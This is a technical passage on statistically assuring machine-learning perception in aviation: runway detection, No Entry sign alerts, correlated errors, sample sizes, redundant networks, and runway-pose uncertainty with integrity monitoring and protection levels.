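Durand and colleagues estimate the detector's failure probability with a statistical verifier. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, developed it with Xwing. Ordinary random testing wastes most of its effort on easy cases, so their method concentrates on conditions where the detector is likely to fail. It works as follows:

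1. The flight simulator X-Plane produces an image for a chosen glide slope and distance, and the software records whether the detector misses the runway.
2. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that interpolates between tested points, predicts the chance of failure at every other point. This is the surrogate, a cheap substitute for running the simulator and detector.
3. The software picks three new points to test. One is where the surrogate is most uncertain, one is on the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one is a random point from the predicted failure region. All three choices favour conditions that are likely in operation, although for the first two this preference fades over time.
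4. The software tests these points, updates the surrogate and repeats the process.

Choosing each test on the basis of earlier results in this way is Bayesian optimisation. The final estimate uses importance sampling, which corrects for having tested some conditions more often than they occur. In this case, the software evaluates the surrogate on a grid of 500 by 500 points and calculates

P(failure) ≈ Σ p(x)·g(x) / Σ p(x)

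where p(x) is how likely condition x is in operation and g(x) is 1 if the surrogate predicts a failure there and 0 if not. If the detector fails in 60% of long-range conditions, for example, but those make up only 0.5% of operation, they add just 0.3% to the failure probability.

Moss and colleagues ran 333 rounds, or 999 simulated images. The detector missed the runway in 571 of them, but most of those conditions were unlikely, so the estimated failure probability was 0.0058. The estimate stabilized after just over 400 images. Random sampling would have found about 6 failures in 999 images. On three artificial problems with known answers, the method's error was below 1%, while the same surrogate had errors of 5% to 26% when test points were chosen uniformly at random. All three ways of choosing points seem to be necessary. In one experiment with two separate failure regions and 90 tests,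 the error was 94% when the software tested only boundary points and 4% when it chose points in all three ways.

Durand and colleagues report the same figure, 0.0058, after only 33 rounds. This is 58 times the allowed 10⁻⁴. They say they stopped early to illustrate what a company could do about a failed requirement. The company could use the detector only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, improve the model in the weak regions, or make test flights to check the simulated results.

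The agreement between the two papers is weak confirmation because they assume different operating conditions. Moss and colleagues give the distance distribution a spread of 1 nautical mile, while Durand and colleagues use 1.5. A detector that failed only beyond 2.76 miles would have a failure probability of about 0.6% under the first assumption and 5.9% under the second. Moss and colleagues warn that the result depends largely on the operating model, and suggest deriving that model from recorded flights.

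The estimate is also a single value without a confidence interval, so it doesn't show how wrong the surrogate might be. The tests could miss a small failure region between the tested points, and a region containing just one in 10,000 operating conditions would reach the 10⁻⁴ target by itself. The published example varies only two parameters, and adding weather, lighting and airports would require many more tests. Finally, the simulation counts missed runways per image, but the requirement is per approach, and converting one into the other requires knowing how long misses persist.

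### The simulation gap

Simulated images make it possible to test dangerous situations, such as an approach far below the normal path. But the detector may behave differently on real images, which contain camera noise, worn paint and weather that the simulator reproduces imperfectly. Durand and colleagues want flight tests to validate any simulator. The verifier identifies a small set of informative points for these flights, although pilots can check only the safe ones.

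The size of the gap can be written exactly. If a is the probability that the detector fails in simulation but works in the matching real situation, and b is the probability of the reverse, then

real failure probability = simulated failure probability − a + b

The dangerous term is b, the probability that the detector fails on a real approach but not on the matching simulated one. Suppose a team compares 300 real approaches with their simulated matches and the detector never fails on only the real one. The team can then conclude with 95% confidence only that b is below about 1%, which is 100 times the allowed failure probability of 10⁻⁴. Showing in this way that b is below 10⁻⁴ would take about as many real approaches as testing the detector directly. Simulation is therefore much better for finding weaknesses than for showing that failures are rare.

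Synthetic images make up about 18% of Xwing's training set. If the simulator used for testing renders runways in a similar style, the detector may do better in simulation than it would in flight.

### How many approaches are enough

The amount of real evidence needed follows from a short calculation. If the detector fails on a fraction p of approaches, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent approaches is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a rate of 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence, n has to be large enough that a detector with exactly this rate would get through without a failure only 5% of the time:

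(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 30,000

As a rule of thumb, n is about 3/p. If one failure occurs, the number of approaches needed rises to about 47,400. The detector has to be much better than the requirement to have a good chance of passing. A detector with a true failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, half the allowed rate, would have only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 approaches without a failure. At a true rate of 10⁻⁵, the chance rises to 74%.

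Recording 30,000 approaches would be difficult but possible for Xwing. At 400 flights a week with one approach each, it would take about 75 weeks if every aircraft carried the camera. The company could replay the recordings through later versions of the model, as long as the developers had not used them to build it. A hazardous condition at 10⁻⁷ would require 30 million approaches and a catastrophic one at 10⁻⁹ would require 3 billion, so testing alone can't demonstrate those rates.

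The nine certification flights provide far less evidence. If each flight made one approach and the detector never failed, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be 28%. Treating all 3,488 images as independent would lower the limit to 0.09%, which is still nine times too high, and successive frames aren't independent. Separate approaches may not be independent either, for instance if several aircraft land at the same airport in the same storm.

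### When the assumed conditions are wrong

Even 30,000 approaches support the requirement only for the mix of conditions in which they took place, because failure probability by Pai's definition depends on how often each condition occurs. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Condition | Failure rate per approach | Share in the test | Share in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 90% | 60% |
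| Day, rain | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5% | 15% |
| Night | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 5% | 25% |

With the test shares, the overall rate is 0.90 × 2 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.05 × 2 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.05 × 3 × 10⁻⁴ = 4.3 × 10⁻⁵, which is less than half the allowed rate. With the operational shares, it is 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, which is above the allowed rate, but no one could tell this from the test result alone.

In practice, the team wouldn't know the three failure rates. If it saw no failures in 30,000 approaches, 1,500 of them at night, the 95% upper limit on the night failure rate would be 3/1,500 = 0.2%. If a quarter of real approaches are at night, they alone could contribute up to 0.25 × 0.002 = 5 × 10⁻⁴ to the overall rate. This is five times the allowed rate, because night approaches are five times as common in operation as in the test.

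When an airline changes its schedule, reweighting lets a team use flight records to update its failure-rate estimate without testing everything again. The uncertainty stays manageable only if the original test included enough approaches in every condition that might become more common. If it included no night approaches, for example, the team has no measured night failure rate to reweight.

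## Emergency braking on the taxiway: errors that persist over time

To convert a failure probability per image, such as the one from Xwing's simulations, into a probability per operation, an analyst has to know how long misses last. Two detectors can both miss one image in ten but differ greatly in safety. If the misses are random, a detector that gets a dozen tries will almost certainly succeed at least once. A detector that misses every image on one approach in ten fails too often to be useful, because extra tries on that approach don't help.

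A system that warns pilots about No Entry signs illustrates the conversion. Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues first assessed its safety in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (2024), and Pai revised the assessment a year later.

### The sign and the stopping distance

At airports, No Entry signs keep aircraft out of areas such as taxiways for traffic in the opposite direction. A forward-facing camera films the taxiway, and a neural network looks for a sign in each image. A post-processing step confirms a sign if the network detects one in enough of 12 successive images. The braking controller then alerts the crew or applies the brakes. Pai analyses only the alert and assumes that the camera and data links work.

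The number 12 depends on an aircraft's stopping distance. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), an aircraft rolls 46 metres during the 3 seconds allowed for the pilot to react. Braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 20 metres, so the alert must come at least 66 metres before the sign. The network must be able to detect the sign from 85 metres, which leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, before the alert is due. That is enough time for 12 images at ten per second. Ten per second is also the minimum camera rate that Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel specified for an earlier runway-sign detector in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*.

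Pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves, so a missing alert is only a minor failure condition, with a ceiling of 10⁻³ per flight hour. Flights average 4 hours, so the ceiling per flight is 4 × 10⁻³. The fault tree allocates 4 × 10⁻⁴ of this to signs that the learned component fails to confirm. An aircraft encounters two signs on an average flight, so the objective is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign. Pai calls this a probability per taxi operation, but it applies to each sign. Dividing the per-flight allocation by two doesn't require failures at the two signs to be independent, because expected numbers of failures add either way.

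Pai keeps these figures from the 2024 assessment but corrects its fault tree, which treated a missing alert as a loss of the alerting function. An alert can also be missing when the system is running normally but the network has not found the sign.

### From one sign to one image

Let p be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. If post-processing needs k detections out of 12, it fails when there are 13 − k or more misses. Pai assumes that misses are independent and equally likely in every image, so their number follows a binomial distribution:

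P(sign not confirmed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 13 − k to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i images are misses. Setting the result to 2 × 10⁻⁴ gives the largest permissible p for each threshold:

| Detections needed to confirm | Misses that prevent confirmation | Largest miss probability per image |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 or more | 0.083 |
| 6 | 7 or more | 0.124 |
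| 5 | 8 or more | 0.172 |

Pai reads slightly higher values off a graph, 0.087 for a threshold of 7 detections and 0.177 for a threshold of 5. He chooses a threshold of 6 and requires a miss probability of at most 0.1, which leaves some margin below 0.124. The network would fail to confirm about 5 signs in 100,000 at a miss probability of 0.1 and four times as many at 0.124, so a small error in the measured miss rate has a large effect on safety.

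He also limits the share of missed images per sequence to 0.187, which is the sum of the expected number of misses (1.2) and one standard deviation (1.04), divided by the 12 images in a sequence. This makes more sense as a limit on the average than on every sequence. Applied to every sequence, it would be too strict, because a detector with p = 0.1 and independent misses would miss three or more images, and so exceed the limit, on 11% of signs.

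Next comes the amount of test data. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an error rate measured on n independent images differs from the true rate by more than ε:

P(|measured rate − true rate| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

If this chance must not exceed δ, then n has to be at least ln(2/δ) / 2ε². Pai sets δ to 0.001 and ε to half the margin between 0.1 and 0.124, which is 0.012. The result is

n ≥ ln(2,000) / (2 × 0.012²) = 7.601 / 0.000288 ≈ 26,393

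A network that scored exactly 0.1 in this test could have a true miss probability of 0.112. It would then fail on about one sign in 10,000, which is still within the objective. The inequality is pessimistic because it holds for any error rate. Pai mentions the normal approximation as an alternative, which would require roughly 6,800 images for error rates near 10%. Either number is far larger than the dataset for the earlier runway-sign prototype, which had 500 synthetic images, 30% of them for testing, and about 50 real ones.

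The 2024 assessment by Dmitriev and colleagues had set a looser requirement. Pai reports that they used a Poisson distribution, allowed a miss probability of 0.19 and required 5 detections. He considers their justification weak and notes that they acknowledged the binomial distribution was more precise. He also goes further than they did by connecting the objective to the generalisation error and the size of the test set.

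The two distributions differ considerably here. A Poisson distribution approximates the binomial well when p is small, but its variance is np instead of np(1 − p), so it overstates the chance of many misses. With p = 0.19, it gives a probability of 0.0025 for eight or more misses, whereas the binomial gives 0.0004. Even the binomial value is twice the objective per sign, and happens to equal the allocation per flight, which is halved to cover two signs.

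A lower threshold also makes false alerts more likely. Suppose the network wrongly detects a sign in 2% of images that don't contain one, and that these errors are independent. The probability of six false detections in 12 such images would be about 5 × 10⁻⁸, and the probability of five about 2 × 10⁻⁶. Pai leaves false detections to future work and says that his requirements are too optimistic because they ignore them.

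### When misses come together

All 12 images come from the same 1.2 seconds, during which the sign grows by less than 30% in the picture and the light, the weather and any dirt on the sign hardly change. The binomial formula treats them as 12 independent chances for the network to find the sign. Pai accepts that the images are correlated and the independence assumption is false.

He doesn't calculate how much this matters, so the following example uses invented correlations. In a beta-binomial model, each sign has its own miss probability, which varies from sign to sign according to a beta distribution with parameters a and b. For a given sign, the 12 images are independent. The average miss probability is a / (a + b), and the correlation between any two images of the same sign is 1 / (a + b + 1). With a = 0.9 and b = 8.1, both are 0.1. The probability of exactly i misses is

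P(i misses) = C(12, i) · B(a + i, b + 12 − i) / B(a, b)

where B is the beta function. Adding up the probabilities for seven to twelve misses gives these results, all for an average miss probability of 0.1:

| Correlation between images | Probability that the sign is not confirmed | Compared with the objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00005 | One quarter |
| 0.01 | 0.00018 | Just below |
| 0.05 | 0.0022 | 11 times |
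| 0.1 | 0.0081 | 41 times |
| 0.3 | 0.044 | 220 times |
| 1 | 0.1 | 500 times |

The detector meets Pai's per-image requirement in every row, but a correlation of about 0.011 between images is enough to raise the probability of failure to the limit set by the objective. Images taken a tenth of a second apart are unlikely to be less correlated than that. If the correlation were 0.1, the detector would have to find the sign in more than 99% of images instead of 90%, which is a miss probability of about 0.009 per image.

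Ordinary changes in weather can produce a correlation of this size. Suppose it rains on 10% of taxi operations, and the network misses 40% of images in rain and 6.7% otherwise. The average miss rate is then 10%, and the correlation is 0.11. Even if misses are independent within each type of weather, the network fails to confirm 16% of signs in rain, so it fails on 1.6% of signs overall, 80 times the objective. This is about twice the beta-binomial result for a similar correlation, so the correlation alone doesn't determine how often the system fails.

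*The missing link* (2021) presents a safety-case method for automated driving that handles persistent errors by treating each condition separately. It considers a car that turns left in front of oncoming traffic because it has repeatedly mismeasured the other vehicle's position. For each condition, the safety case bounds the probability of each pattern of single-frame errors, and it then combines these bounds into one for the whole sequence. If precipitation causes the errors, the analyst may treat them as independent given that there is precipitation. This is a much weaker assumption than independence everywhere, but it works only if the listed conditions account for the correlation. Heavy and light rain might need separate entries, and a badly faded sign can cause correlated errors in any weather.

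Pai replies that he uses the binomial model to specify requirements, not to show that a detector meets them. Verification must use correlated data. He also argues that random errors lie between perfect behaviour and the worst case, so requirements derived from them are the minimum the system needs.

The distinction between specification and verification is sound, but it relies almost entirely on the requirement that the average probability of missing a sign be below 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. A team has to test this on whole sequences, in their original order and with the post-processing included. A detector could pass every test of its miss rate per image and still fail this one, as the detector in the rain example does. Pai's claim that the derived requirements meet the objective "by construction" is true only for independent misses. Most of the correlated cases in the table fail, although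 they also lie between perfect behaviour and the worst case.

Testing whole sequences requires a lot of data. It would take about 15,000 independent encounters with a sign, with no failures, to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter, by the zero-failure calculation for Xwing's detector.

Fewer recordings can at least reveal the problem early. With independent misses at p = 0.1, the number of misses per sequence has a variance of 1.08. A correlation r multiplies this by 1 + 11r, so at r = 0.1 the variance rises to 2.27. The team can count the misses in each sequence and estimate r from their spread. A correlation of 0.1 should be obvious after a few hundred sequences, while one of 0.01 would need roughly 800 to be distinguishable from chance.

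### Isolated errors and runs of errors

According to Cima and colleagues, a network's large error on one video frame may or may not be followed by a higher chance of error on the next. If the error comes from a quirk of the network at one particular input, changing a single pixel might be enough to get the right answer, and an error on the next frame is no more likely than usual. Another error is more likely if the training data are sparse in that part of the operational design domain or the task is harder there.

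They associate isolated errors with aleatory uncertainty and runs of errors with epistemic uncertainty. This helps in choosing remedies, since new training data can eliminate many runs, but an error's duration doesn't reliably show whether more data would remove it. Fog is a source of aleatory uncertainty, yet it can make a network miss every frame for minutes. An isolated error on an unusual input may disappear with more training, which would make it epistemic.

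*Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) gives a practical rule for finding isolated misses in a recording. A frame counts as an isolated miss if the detector's confidence is at least 0.5 on the frames before and after it, but on the frame itself is below 0.6 and at least 10% lower than on the previous frame. Post-processing bridges such gaps well. The 6-out-of-12 rule for No Entry signs tolerates six such misses.

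Runs are more dangerous because the post-processing runs out of detections. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped vehicle, and its tracking software loses the vehicle after 9 consecutive misses. Another 5 misses lead to a crash. If the detector misses 10% of frames independently, the probability of missing 14 given frames in a row is 10⁻¹⁴. Suppose instead that it misses the same 10% of frames but its misses last five frames on average. After one miss, the next frame is then also a miss with probability 0.8, and 14 misses in a row have a probability of

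0.1 × 0.8¹³ ≈ 0.0055

Misses that persist over time can be modelled as a Markov chain, in which the probability of a miss depends only on whether the previous frame was also a miss. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) tests simulated cars with misses of this kind. Its experiments separately set the share of time during which the car fails to detect an obstacle and the average duration of each state (detecting or missing the obstacle), up to 10 seconds. An engineer could test the braking system the same way before the network exists, to find out how long a run of misses the design can tolerate.

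*Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) attributes such runs of errors to hidden properties of the object and its surroundings, such as a shape that the detector handles badly. It proposes that tracking software should estimate both each object's position and whether the detector can currently detect it. If an object has been hard to detect, another miss is weak evidence that it has gone. This helps maintain an existing track, but it can't help with a No Entry sign that the detector has never found.

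### What a filter assumes about errors

Daedalean's landing system smooths the network's measurements with a Kalman filter, which gives more weight to measurements that are assumed to be more precise.

Cima and colleagues list several conditions that the usual theory of the Kalman filter relies on. The measurement errors must average zero, have known variances, and be uncorrelated from one frame to the next. They must also be uncorrelated with the random disturbances to the aircraft's motion and with any error in the starting estimate. They don't have to be normally distributed, but if they are, no other filter is more accurate on average. Otherwise, the Kalman filter is still the best linear filter.

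A performance guarantee for the network doesn't establish these conditions. It limits the average size of the errors, and that limit is always above zero, so the errors could all be small and in the same direction. Cima and colleagues recommend changing the training data to remove such a bias, or finding the situations in which it occurs and dealing with them separately. The team can then test statistically whether the remaining errors average zero. Cima and colleagues also recommend testing by subsets to find the situations in which runs of errors occur.

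If errors persist, the filter reports much more precision than it has. Suppose it estimates a constant altitude from measurements with a standard deviation of 10 metres. In this simple case the filter just averages the measurements, and it calculates its own uncertainty by dividing 10 metres by the square root of the number of frames. If the errors on successive frames have a correlation of 0.99, which falls off as 0.99ᵏ for frames k steps apart, the true uncertainty is much larger:

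| Frames | Standard deviation the filter reports | Actual standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 m | 10 m |
| 100 | 1.0 m | 8.6 m |
| 1,000 | 0.3 m | 4.2 m |

The estimate improves, but the reported precision improves much faster. Software that uses the reported precision to decide whether a landing may continue could accept a position that is several metres wrong. If the error were a constant 10 metres, the estimate would never improve.

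Many filters also discard measurements that are far from the prediction. This removes a single outlier, but it doesn't catch an error that builds up slowly, because each measurement is close to the last and the prediction drifts along with them. One standard remedy is to have the filter estimate the persistent error as well. Engineers then have to measure how long errors typically last and give the filter other information, such as GPS, that distinguishes a measurement error from real motion.

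### What a long recording is worth

Correlation also reduces the amount of evidence in test data. Let each frame's error have variance σ², and let frames k steps apart have correlation ρᵏ, as in a first-order autoregressive model. The variance of the average over n independent frames would be σ²/n. With correlation, every pair of frames adds a further term, and for a long recording the total is approximately

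variance of the average ≈ (σ²/n) · (1 + 2ρ + 2ρ² + 2ρ³ + …) = (σ²/n) · (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

The recording is therefore worth n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent frames, which is called the effective sample size. For 100,000 frames and ρ = 0.99, this is

100,000 × 0.01 / 1.99 ≈ 500

At ten images per second, 100,000 frames take 2.8 hours to record, and with ρ = 0.99 the correlation falls to one half after about 7 seconds. If the measured miss rate is 10%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±2.6 percentage points. Treating the frames as independent would give ±0.2 points. Pai allows a tolerance of 1.2 points, so the recording is much too short, although it would appear more than sufficient if the frames were treated as independent.

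Taxi recordings come in short groups of images, one group per sign. A group of m images with correlation r between every pair is equivalent to m / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent images. With twelve images per sign and r = 0.1, each group is equivalent to 5.7 independent images, so matching 26,393 independent images would take about 4,600 signs. It would take 26,393 signs if the images in each group were perfectly correlated. This is only a rough guide, because Hoeffding's inequality applies to independent samples.

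Published work offers little help in choosing r. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) estimates how much data a self-driving car would need for a direct safety test. It assumes that frames less than 1 metre apart are strongly correlated and that little correlation remains after 10 metres. The braking system takes its 12 images over about 19 metres, so under this assumption they would be equivalent to anywhere from 2 to 12 independent images. The assumption is explicitly ad hoc and was made for cars on roads.

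An effective sample size applies only to an average, such as the miss rate per image. For the requirement, which is set per taxi operation, each sign is one observation, however many images the camera takes of it. A camera with a higher frame rate would make the test statistics look better without adding any signs.

### Two networks that make the same mistake

Adding a second network is an obvious response to persistent errors. If each network fails once in 1,000 cases and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. In general, for two networks with failure probabilities p₁ and p₂ and failure correlation c,

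P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + c · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

This is just the definition of correlation, rearranged. With p₁ = p₂ = 0.001:

| Failure correlation | Probability that both fail |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 2 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.6 | 6 in 10,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes joint failure about 100 times as likely as it would be under independence. The product p₁p₂ becomes the larger term only when the correlation is below 0.001.

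Measured correlations are much higher. Gottschalk and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten characters and small photographs, increasingly varying their training data, structure and starting parameters. Even the most diverse networks had failure correlations close to 0.60. At that level, a second network would prevent only 40% of the first one's failures. Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Giving the networks different views of the same three-dimensional object, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more effectively, but not enough to justify treating the networks as independent. These tasks are simple and have relatively high error rates, so the 0.60 figure can't be used in an aircraft's fault tree, but it does show that different training data and a different design don't prove independence.

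Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, also found correlated errors throughout their experiments, particularly between models with similar algorithms, shared training data or a common pre-trained model. Conventional software has the same problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs for the same task failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers with similar training made similar mistakes on the hard cases. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus later repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents and again found many shared failures.

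In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues tried to make two sign detectors as different as possible. The networks have different structures, and different people developed them in different programming languages. One learned from images from the FlightGear simulator and the other from X-Plane images. A monitor compares their outputs and withholds the result if the networks report different types of sign or if their bounding boxes overlap by less than 32%. The researchers argue that this arrangement allows two networks developed to assurance level D to form a system at level C.

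The separate datasets protect against faults peculiar to one simulator, but both cover the same conditions, which include three US airports, distances of 10 to 16 metres, and four times of day, none of them night. If the aircraft taxis at night or the system has to find a sign 85 metres away, neither network was trained for those conditions, and both are likely to fail for as long as they last.

The monitor also does not reduce missed signs. It can catch a wrong answer if the networks are wrong in different ways, which is why *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) considers both the failure correlation and whether the failures are identical. But if both networks must report a sign, the system misses it whenever either network misses it. Two networks that each miss the sign in 10% of images would together miss it in 19% if their misses were independent.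 If one detection is enough, the system misses only 1%, or 6.4% with a correlation of 0.6, but it also accepts every false detection by either network. The better arrangement depends on whether a missing alert or a false one is more dangerous.

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) suggests more radical differences, such as combining a neural network with a decision tree or using a conventional program to monitor the network. It acknowledges that it is difficult to estimate how many common failures this prevents. Proving independence with data is no easier than testing the whole system, because it takes about 3 million independent cases without a joint failure to show directly that two networks fail together less than once in a million cases.

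## Runway position estimates that report their own uncertainty

A Kalman filter needs a variance for every measurement, and the software that decides whether a landing may continue needs an estimate of how wrong the position could be. A network can supply both if it reports an uncertainty with each output, as the extractor in Daedalean's landing system does. Valentin and colleagues, at Stanford University and Airbus, built a network that reports an uncertainty for each corner of the runway. Conventional software then uses these uncertainties to check whether the four corners are consistent with each other.

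### A spread for each corner

The network receives a 224-by-224-pixel crop containing the runway. For each runway corner, it calculates scores on a coarse grid, converts them into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the grid positions. The average can fall between grid cells, so even a coarse grid can give positions accurate to less than a pixel. Another layer outputs a horizontal and a vertical standard deviation for each corner.

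Nobody can label an image with its correct standard deviation, so the network has to learn it from its own errors. If e is the error in one coordinate and σ is the reported standard deviation, the loss for a normal distribution is, apart from a constant,

e² / 2σ² + ln σ

The first term penalises a σ that is too small, and the second penalises one that is too large. For an error of 2 pixels, the loss is 2.0 at σ = 1, 1.2 at σ = 2 and 1.5 at σ = 4. Over many images that the network does not distinguish, the loss is lowest when σ² equals their average squared error. Training therefore moves σ towards the typical size of the network's errors on images of that kind.

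Valentin and colleagues used 10,093 images from LARD for training and 1,261 for validation. They compared their weighted-average output with a conventional output layer on three standard networks:

| Network | Average error, conventional output (pixels) | Average error, weighted average (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.46 | 0.80 |
| ResNet50 | 2.50 | 0.65 |
| EfficientNet B5 | 10.59 | 0.50 |

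These are pixels of the crop. If a runway was too large for the crop, the team halved the image's resolution until the runway fitted, so a crop pixel can cover several camera pixels when the aircraft is close to the runway.

### Checking the calibration

An uncertainty estimate is calibrated if errors of each size occur as often as it predicts. With a normal distribution, about 68% of errors should be within one predicted standard deviation and 95% within two. Valentin and colleagues checked this for ResNet18, whose predicted standard deviations were typically about 1 pixel. The model was close to calibrated but slightly overconfident, and they suggest increasing every standard deviation by about 20% for safety-critical use.

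Without that correction, about 60% of normally distributed errors would be within one reported standard deviation and 90% within two. The effect is much larger for rare errors, and errors beyond five reported standard deviations would be about 54 times as common as predicted.

The validation set, with about 10,000 coordinate errors, is too small to check such rare errors. Under a normal distribution, only one error in 1.7 million is beyond five standard deviations. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* gives several reasons to expect more large errors than a normal distribution predicts, including hidden corners, ambiguous images and labelling mistakes. It therefore offers an alternative, the Student-t distribution, which allows for more extreme errors and fitted best on a collection of everyday photographs. With four degrees of freedom, for example, about one error in 500 is beyond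 five standard deviations.

The same paper's method adds the uncertainty outputs to an already trained network without changing its position predictions. This is useful if a company has already validated those predictions.

Calibration alone doesn't make an estimate useful. A network that reported the same standard deviation for every image could be roughly calibrated on average, but its reported uncertainty would be no higher for a blurred image than for a clear one. Valentin and colleagues therefore also measure sharpness, which is how small the reported standard deviations are.

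Their calibration result may not apply to new airports, because they split the LARD images at random and the same runway could appear in both training and validation. Dario and colleagues kept all images of a runway in the same set because they considered the images too similar to separate. In Daedalean's tests, only 22% of errors on unfamiliar runways were within one reported standard deviation.

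### From pixels to metres

The software searches for the aircraft position and orientation that make the known runway corners project as closely as possible onto the predicted ones. Corners with a small σ count more. The software then calculates how uncertainty in the predicted corners affects the estimated position and orientation.

The runway's width gives a simple example. A runway of width W at distance Z appears w = fW/Z pixels wide, where f is the focal length in pixels. One metre of extra distance reduces w by about fW/Z² pixels, so an uncertainty of σ_w pixels in the width becomes a distance uncertainty of

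σ_Z = σ_w · Z² / (fW)

*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) simulates a camera with a focal length of about 7,350 pixels and a runway 50 metres wide. If the position of each runway edge in the image has a standard deviation of 1 pixel, the runway's width in the image has a standard deviation of 1.4 pixels. The standard deviation of the estimated distance is then about 4 metres at 1,000 metres and 15 metres at 2,000 metres. Doubling the distance quadruples this uncertainty even if the edges are located equally accurately in the image.

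For all six unknowns (three for position and three for orientation), the covariance matrix of the result is

(Hᵀ Σ⁻¹ H)⁻¹

where Σ contains the corners' variances and H lists how far each corner moves in the image when each unknown changes slightly. This is an approximation, because it treats the movement as proportional to the change. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Parameter Estimators and Calibration Metrics for Pose Estimation from Image Features*, compared it with two slower methods and found that it can be sharp and well calibrated but is sometimes overconfident. A Kalman filter made the position estimates 50% sharper during an approach while keeping them calibrated on average. The benefit would be smaller if errors persisted from frame to frame.

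### Rejecting corners that don't fit together

A satellite-navigation receiver that gets signals from more satellites than it needs can check whether they agree. Aviation calls this receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, or RAIM. Valentin and colleagues adapted it to runway corners:

1. The software finds the position and orientation that best fit the four predicted corners.
2. It projects the known runway corners back into the image from there.
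3. It divides each difference between a projected and a predicted coordinate by the reported σ, then adds up the squares.
4. If the sum exceeds a threshold, it rejects the whole set of corners.

If the reported uncertainties are correct, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, because four corners give eight coordinates and the fit has six unknowns. The chance that the sum exceeds a threshold T is e^(−T/2), so a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 requires T ≈ 23.

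This calculation depends on the standard deviations being well calibrated. If they should be 20% larger, the sum is 1.44 times its correct value and the false-alarm rate rises to about one in 3,000. If the standard deviations are too large, the sum is too small and the test misses more faults.

To test the method, Valentin and colleagues simulated a mistake in which the network places the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. The sums for these cases were clearly separate from those for normal cases, which closely followed the expected distribution. But this was only one kind of fault, and it displaces two corners. Bruvik and colleagues show that a four-corner test can cover arbitrary faults in only one corner at a time. If two corners are wrong, the other two provide only four numbers, too few to determine six unknowns. Some two-corner faults will produce unusual sums, as this one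 did, but others will fit a wrong position perfectly.

Valentin and colleagues also point out that the test gets worse as the corners' errors become more correlated. If all four corners shift left by the same amount, the image looks almost the same as if the aircraft's nose had turned slightly to the right, so the software finds a good fit with the wrong orientation.

A similar problem arises if the network has learned a bias from its training labels, for example because the corners were marked 1 metre inside the runway edges. In Bruvik and colleagues' simulated setting, with the aircraft 1,000 metres from a 3-kilometre runway, the calculated distance would be about 42 metres too long. The sum of squares would increase by only about 4, so the test would almost always accept the result.

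### Bounding the error that remains

Satellite navigation deals with undetected faults by calculating a protection level, a bound on the position error that holds with a specified probability even if the test has missed a fault. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the largest error the operation can tolerate, the system declares itself unavailable. Bruvik and colleagues calculate it for each position and orientation axis as

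protection level = k·σ + g·λ

The term k·σ covers ordinary noise, where σ is now the standard deviation along that axis and k depends on the permitted risk. The term g·λ covers an undetected fault, where λ is the largest disturbance to the test that has more than the permitted chance of going undetected, and g is the worst-case position error per unit of disturbance.

In their simulation every coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 pixel. The protection level for distance along the approach is:

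| Distance to runway | Points used | Orientation | Protection level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 4 | Estimated from the image | Over 700 m |
| 2 km | 4 | Known from other instruments | Under 140 m |
| 1 km | 4 | Estimated from the image | Over 400 m |
| 1 km | 20 | Estimated from the image | About 32 m |
| 1 km | 30 | Estimated from the image | Under 26 m |

Locating the four runway corners with an accuracy of 1 pixel leaves a very loose bound on distance, partly because a change in distance and a change in pitch move the corners in nearly the same way. Extra points along the runway edges tighten the bound a lot in the simulation, but the simulation gives each point an independent error. Neighbouring points on the same worn or shadowed edge would probably share some of their error, so the real improvement would be smaller.

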